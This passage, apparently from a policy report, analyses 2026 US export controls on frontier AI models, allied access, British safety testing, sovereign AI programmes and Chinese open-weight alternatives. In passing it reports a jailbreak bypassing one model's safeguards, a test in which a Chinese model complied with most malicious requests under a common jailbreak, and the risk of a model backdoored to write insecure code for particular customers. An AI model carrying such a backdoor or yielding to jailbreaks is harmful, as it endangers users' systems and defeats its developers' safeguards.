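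Later evidence weakened this case. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit as Fable 5, so attackers could get the same help elsewhere while the order was in force. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

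The order was hardest to defend for Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could let members of the public bypass its safeguards, but Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations. Amazon's finding therefore gave Washington no obvious new reason to withdraw it. Officials may have had separate worries about hostile intelligence services obtaining Mythos 5, but the letter did not specify them.

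Critics also say that such orders drive customers to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised that customers could use it across borders. They add that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. However, Z.ai must have built GLM-5.2 before the order, and nearly all of the growth must have come before it too. The order gave Z.ai a good sales argument, but these figures don't show how many customers Z.ai won because of it.

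The process was poor even if officials were right about the danger. The Commerce Department acted on a concern raised by another technology company and, S&P Global reported, without an interagency review. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic since March, when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on military uses of its models. The dispute made retaliation easy to suspect, though nobody has shown that it was the motive.

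Rasser proposes an agency, created by law, that would test security claims about any developer's models and choose a remedy proportionate to the risk. It would also work towards recognising allied reviews. Such an agency might have paused Fable 5 for a few days while it checked Amazon's report, and left Mythos 5 available to its vetted users. Washington could have defended that response much more easily than an 18-day ban on both models.

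### Release by arrangement

On 26 June, the day the US government restored American organisations' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced a limited release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown the model to the government, which asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and had told the government who those partners were. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it and the government worked out a "repeatable process" for future models.

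Washington made a request in this case, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that released a model the government was worried about. Anthropic had shown officials Fable 5 before launch, and that had not protected it. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary when the government can threaten export controls at the last minute.

The meaning of "trusted partner" varied. In Lutnick's letter it meant the organisations on an approved list, in OpenAI's announcement the first users of GPT-5.6, and at Evian it could mean countries. An ally could therefore be a trusted partner in Pax Silica and still have no access to a particular model.

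The executive order gave officials until about 1 August to design the review framework. The administration still had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

The executive order contains no such ban, but it allows US agencies up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. A developer that follows the procedure would therefore normally show the model to Washington before London or Brussels. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials examine models but sets out their powers in a published law. Without a published American rule, an ally that doesn't get a model can't easily tell whether the framework forbids it, officials object, or the developer is being careful.

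### British testers lose access and regain it

AISI's early access to American models depends on voluntary agreements with the developers. In the summer, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the institute could test almost every frontier model before release.

Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time the company had excluded the institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the institute had not lost access to every developer.

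Later that month, news reports revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the United States had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted American systems to be secure before developers shared the models with partners. This was a reasonable concern, because if a new model can find flaws in American government networks, officials will want to repair them before anyone else can use the model. But a long delay would make AISI less useful, because it could no longer warn developers about weak safeguards before a launch.

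The White House had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph also reported that Narayan had lobbied privately (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Britain does not seem to have changed its position on regulation to regain access, since Narayan was about to give a speech saying that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, a view that Trump rejects.

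This is the best evidence from 2026 that an ally changed American policy on access to models, although one newspaper's account can't show that the lobbying was decisive. Britain was asking for less than in June, when it had wanted an exemption for the whole country. AISI had also shown it was useful by finding weaknesses in Fable 5 within hours. American developers and officials would lose that help if they kept AISI out, which in the bargaining model made Washington's fallback worse.

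### Who could use the strongest models by late 2026

Customers in allied countries could use Fable 5 again from July. Versions with fewer cybersecurity safeguards remained restricted, and only approved Glasswing partners, which could include foreign organisations, could use Mythos 5.1. After the controls ended, Anthropic and the administration went ahead with a plan to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but Axios reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

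US agencies had the earliest access through the voluntary review, and developers could also show new models to AISI before release. This helped Britain understand the risks, but permission to test a model did not entitle British hospitals or power companies to use it for their own defence.

The EU was less well placed in early July, when it was still negotiating for access to Mythos and using OpenAI's model in the meantime. Since August, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models, and its AI Office can demand access to evaluate them. RUSI says developers are reluctant to share models with the office because it is also their regulator. Like AISI's testing, these powers help officials judge a model's risks, but they do not entitle ENISA to use the model to find flaws in European networks.

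## How far the earlier cases apply to AI

European governments could defy Washington in 1982 because much of the pipeline equipment was already in their factories. An ally that rents a hosted AI model has nothing comparable, since the supplier can switch the model off within hours. An ally that runs an open-weight model on its own chips is much safer, but the strongest of these models come from Chinese developers, who also rely on American chips.

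The earlier cases are encouraging only if the United States needs things from its allies, technology keeps working after delivery, and an ally can build a substitute in time or buy one elsewhere. The cases also suggest that Washington can usually make its companies obey. That might change if several American AI companies compete for allied customers and promise to protect them.

### What allies could afford to withhold

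American AI companies need allied goods at almost every stage of production. An ally's bargaining power depends on whether it could stop supplying these companies without hurting itself more than it hurts them.

| What American AI needs | Main providers | What they would lose by withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, Germany | ASML's best customers and the American parts for its next machines |
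| Chip fabrication and packaging | Taiwan | Its most important industry and perhaps American military support |
| Fast memory | South Korea | Very profitable sales during a boom |
| Silicon wafers and chemicals | Japan | Sales, including those to Taiwanese and Korean factories |
| Sites and electricity | Gulf states, Malaysia, Nordic countries | Investment that could go to another country |
| Revenue from public contracts | Every ally | Better or cheaper software for some offices |
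| Help with policing exports to China | Netherlands, Japan, Singapore and others | Little at first, but Washington may tighten its rules |

An ally would do the most damage to American AI by withholding machines, chips or memory, but it would also cut off its own supply. If Taiwan stopped making Nvidia's processors, data centres in Munich and Osaka would go without them too. Japan was better placed in 1988, because its computer makers could use Japanese memory chips whatever happened to sales abroad. South Korea's AI memory, by contrast, is of little use without a processor, and the best processors are American designs.

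Data centre sites are easier to withhold but also easier to replace. Computer Weekly cites an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, that powering a 100-megawatt data centre costs about £226.5 million a year in Britain, £156.3 million in France and £67 million in Sweden. On cost alone, an American company would lose little if Britain withheld a site, though it might lose more if Sweden did. Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's data centres, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also warns that adversaries may increasingly see such sites as targets, which puts the host country at some risk.

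A host government's bargaining position improves after a company has built there. Microsoft plans to more than double its European data-centre capacity between 2023 and 2027, and has said that these investments "aren't on wheels". But many European hospitals and ministries use the same data centres, so a host government that interfered with the facilities could hurt its own services.

Public contracts are probably what allies can withhold with the least harm to themselves. In June 2026, France's domestic intelligence agency announced that it was replacing the American firm Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, for large-scale data processing. Its German counterpart has also changed suppliers, according to the German Marshall Fund. Both agencies gave up a product they knew, but neither put its country's chip supply at risk. The loss falls on Palantir, though, and puts little pressure on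 the officials who decide on export controls.

Allies can also withhold effort on enforcement. The German Marshall Fund argues that a credible system of export controls on frontier AI needs the active participation of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and others. CoCom's members showed how easily a government can under-enforce a rule it dislikes. American law can now subject a Dutch machine to US export controls without Dutch consent, but inspecting a warehouse in Rotterdam or Johor still requires local officials. A government that neglects this work risks the kind of licence requirement that Washington imposed on Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026, so the tactic suits a country that Washington is reluctant to punish.

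### What keeps working after a cut-off

The CDC 6600 that France's atomic energy commission received in 1967 would have kept working even if Washington had withdrawn its approval the next day. It would eventually have needed spare parts, but the French would have had time to find some. Users of a hosted model have no such time when access is cut off, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge had warned that American export controls, sanctions and cloud contracts all allow access to be ended, and that the governments affected would have no recourse.

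Chips that an ally owns and operates are much more like the computer in Paris. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 of them, 5% fail each year and Washington allows no replacements. After three years it would still have about 8,600. Falling behind would be a bigger problem than breakdowns. Nvidia's B200 already has more than twice the H100's rated processing power, so competitors who could still buy new chips would soon pull ahead. The ministry would also miss software updates. These losses would be serious, but they would build up over years, which would give the government time to negotiate.

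Chips on allied soil that an American company operates are less secure, because Washington can order the company to stop the service. Microsoft offers a partial remedy. Its customers can run AI models on their own hardware, even without an outside connection, according to *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026). A model installed this way would keep working after an order to end hosted services. However, the developer has to trust the customer with a copy of the model, which is a lot to ask for a model like Mythos.

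An open-weight model is a set of files, and nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. In one respect it is safer to depend on than any earlier technology, because an agency can copy it at almost no cost and give it to a neighbouring country. However, it becomes outdated, which matters most in cybersecurity. It also needs chips. Holding 750 billion parameters at one byte each takes 750 gigabytes of fast memory, or ten H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A ministry could afford that many, but serving a whole civil service would take far more.

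### What sovereign AI programmes can buy

Governments are spending billions on technological sovereignty, but IPPR's *Locked in* points out that it is still unclear how much control they can achieve. Developers rarely publish what a frontier model costs. The United States Studies Centre cites a forecast that a single training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and the data centres cost far more. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the largest cloud companies will spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or roughly $2 billion a day. That money pays for running models as well as training them, so it is not the price of one model, but it does show how much spending a national programme is competing with.

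| Programme | Money | Compute | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen Sovereign (Britain) | Support from a £500 million programme | 500,000 chip-hours | Late 2026 |
| Public compute (Britain) | Up to £2 billion | Two new AI supercomputers, with more to follow | By 2030 |
| Technological Sovereignty Package (EU) | Depends partly on the EU's next long-term budget | Depends on a proposed law to expand data centres | New budget starts in 2028 |
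| Noetra (Japan) | Investment from 44 companies and organisations | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors | Around 2028 to 2030 |

Lumen Sovereign is the British model closest to completion. Its developer is Cosine, a London start-up founded in 2022. The government gave Cosine 500,000 chip-hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and took an option to invest in its next funding round, according to Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*. One chip-hour is one processor working for an hour. Each Isambard processor is roughly comparable to an H100, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using compute equal to about 1.7 million H100s. Cosine's whole allowance therefore equals about 18 minutes of OpenAI's total:

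500,000 ÷ 1,700,000 ≈ 0.29 hours

OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers, so the gap in training compute is smaller than this, though still enormous. A university team building a multilingual language model has already used more than half a million chip-hours on the same machine, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

Cosine can work with so little because it is starting from a proven model design. *Building Lumen Sovereign* (Cosine, 2026) describes enlarging that design and continuing its training. About a third of the compute will go to software engineering and the rest to jobs such as cybersecurity testing, investigating suspected money laundering and coordinating clinical trials. Banks and defence firms could run the finished model on computers with no outside connection, which would be useful during a cut-off even if the model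 were well behind Fable 5.

Cosine promises "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", but its project uses Isambard-AI, which runs on Nvidia chips. The project also has weaker commercial support than Airbus, which had binding orders from its first customers. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large companies have signed memoranda of understanding to help shape the model. A memorandum does not oblige a company to buy anything, and Cosine's backers have so far promised mainly advice.

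Britain is spending more on hardware. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* commits up to £2 billion to public compute by 2030. Blackman's *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) describes a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, and Constantin reports a further pledge of £400 million for sovereign compute. These announcements may overlap, so their sum would probably overstate the total. In September, British technology executives asked for £20 billion in an open letter (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*), which would match only about two weeks of the big cloud companies' spending.

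The EU's package is harder to assess because much of it is strategy and proposed law. RUSI describes plans for European open-source AI tools and for more of the infrastructure that frontier AI needs, but doubts whether the push for sovereignty will bring real independence. The German Marshall Fund thinks full technological sovereignty is unachievable. It expects Europe to move national security data onto European systems first and to leave American technology in place for most businesses. A joint programme of the kind Brookings proposes would have more influence than any national one, but it is only a proposal.

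Some people would rather not try to build frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* recommends a national laboratory for open-source AI, which would build on models that others have published. Britain took a similar approach in December when it awarded the start-up Doubleword £2 million over 18 months to make models cheaper to run on British infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026). Cheaper running costs would help if American models became unavailable, because a country with few chips could serve more people with whatever model it had left.

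Ariane took more than six years from approval to first flight, and Plan Calcul never caught up with IBM. An ally can produce a usable AI model much faster because it can start from a published one, but it cannot build a chip factory this way. Building a second source in time is therefore realistic for ordinary government work, doubtful for the hardest cybersecurity tasks, and far out of reach for the chips that AI models run on.

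### Chinese models as another supplier

When Washington refused France a computer in the 1960s, nobody else sold one as good. Today, a government that loses access to an American AI model can download a Chinese one the same day. Several of America's partners already build on Chinese models, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which both belong to Pax Silica. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think both use Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

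How far these models trail depends on the task. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the strongest Chinese models do most of what Fable 5 does, but thinks they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

Using a Chinese model also carries security risks. An agency can keep its data from going to China by running the model on its own servers and blocking outside connections. A greater worry is that the developer could have trained the model to misbehave in rare circumstances, for example by writing insecure code for a particular customer. Nobody can yet inspect a large model well enough to rule this out. An agency can limit the damage by testing the model and keeping it away from sensitive systems, but it has to give the model access to those systems if it wants the model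 to search them for flaws.

Weak safeguards are a more ordinary problem. In 2025, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre found that the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The centre is part of a government that wants allies to buy American technology, and newer Chinese models may do better. Still, a bank that let such a model read customers' emails would need to add its own strong protections.

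The fallback also depends on American policy, because Chinese developers want American chips. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using banned Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models, and of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about three weeks in total when K3 appeared, so any copying of it must have come late in K3's development.

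Other reports support the point about chips. Moonshot was reportedly seeking more of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for K4, a much larger model (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). Bloomberg later found documents showing that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

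A week after the November rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas compute. Z.ai had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation and said the chip rule could delay the model into 2027. The sources were anonymous, and Chinese companies have some interest in making the rule look harmful to investors and foreign partners, but the article described trouble at two different developers at the same time.

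A slower schedule would hurt allied users too. Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind the best American one at release. With a release every six months, a customer who uses only Moonshot's models is ten months behind just before the next one arrives, and seven months behind on average. With a release every 12 months, those gaps grow to 16 and ten months. The 12-month estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that Moonshot could still get within four months of the frontier with less compute. A customer who switches between Chinese developers would do somewhat better, unless the same restrictions delay all of them.

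Z.ai has tried to work around the shortage. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and it says a new design lets the model match others three or four times the size. If that is true in practice, smaller models could keep the fallback available with fewer chips, for Chinese developers and for the allies that run their models.

Washington cannot take back a Chinese model that an ally has already downloaded, but it can delay and weaken the next one, and it wants allies to help. An ally that stops Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips on its territory may be protecting its security, but it also worsens its own alternative to American AI, which lowers *a* in the bargaining model. The ally could reasonably ask for firmer access to American models in return, especially as few other developers are close. France's Mistral has grown steadily. Japan's Sakana advertises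 its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", but this is a sales claim and offers little evidence of how the model would perform in a ministry.

### Whether company promises bind anyone

Competition between American AI companies has already helped allies a little, since European defenders could still use OpenAI's cybersecurity model during the June suspension. But RUSI points out that, without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate with Washington alone. Giving the US government early access can also help a developer win contracts, and a developer that refuses may lose business to a rival. Washington can therefore play the companies off against each other, and allies have no similar leverage over them.

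Several companies have tried to reassure foreign customers, and Microsoft has made the most detailed promise. In April 2025, it said it would "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, including in court. A year later, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel reported that this commitment was legally binding in Microsoft's contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

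Microsoft has promised to fight an order, but not to disobey it, and its plans recognize that a court might make it suspend services. Nor does Microsoft say in the announcement that it would keep the service running during the case. A lawsuit against an export control would be difficult because American law largely exempts such controls from ordinary court review. Microsoft cites its record of suing the US government, including four lawsuits during Barack Obama's presidency, but its examples concern customers' privacy and employees' immigration rights.

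The promise may not have helped in June either. It covers cloud operations in Europe, while the June order concerned another company's models, so Microsoft might have had nothing to contest. The contractual commitment is to national governments and the Commission, so a private hospital or a small manufacturer would need its own.

flyingpenguin's *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* dismisses the pledge, objecting that it covers orders to cut off service but not American warrants for data stored in Europe. The clause does omit such warrants, but Microsoft has separately promised to challenge demands for European customers' data where it has a legal basis, and to compensate customers if it discloses their data in breach of EU law. A case from May 2025 raises more doubt about the pledge. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court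 had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. Even if that is right, it is unclear whether the pledge would have covered one person under sanctions.

The contracts could still matter, because European judges can enforce them. In 1982, a Dutch court held that the American pipeline rule did not excuse Sensor Nederland from its contract. Microsoft has far more property in Europe than Sensor did, so losing a case there could be expensive. If the American government ordered a suspension, Microsoft would have to weigh that cost against American penalties, and might press for an exemption. An American developer with few assets in Europe would face much less of this pressure.

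Microsoft's backup plan may be worth more to Europeans than its promise to sue. The company has said it will keep copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forces it to suspend services. It has also arranged for Delos Cloud, a German company, to help keep services running in a crisis. These partners would be in much the same position as Alsthom, General Electric's French licensee, in 1982. They would have the know-how, but Washington could claim that using it broke American law. A European government might then have to order them to carry on, and they would still need enough chips and engineers to run the service without Microsoft.
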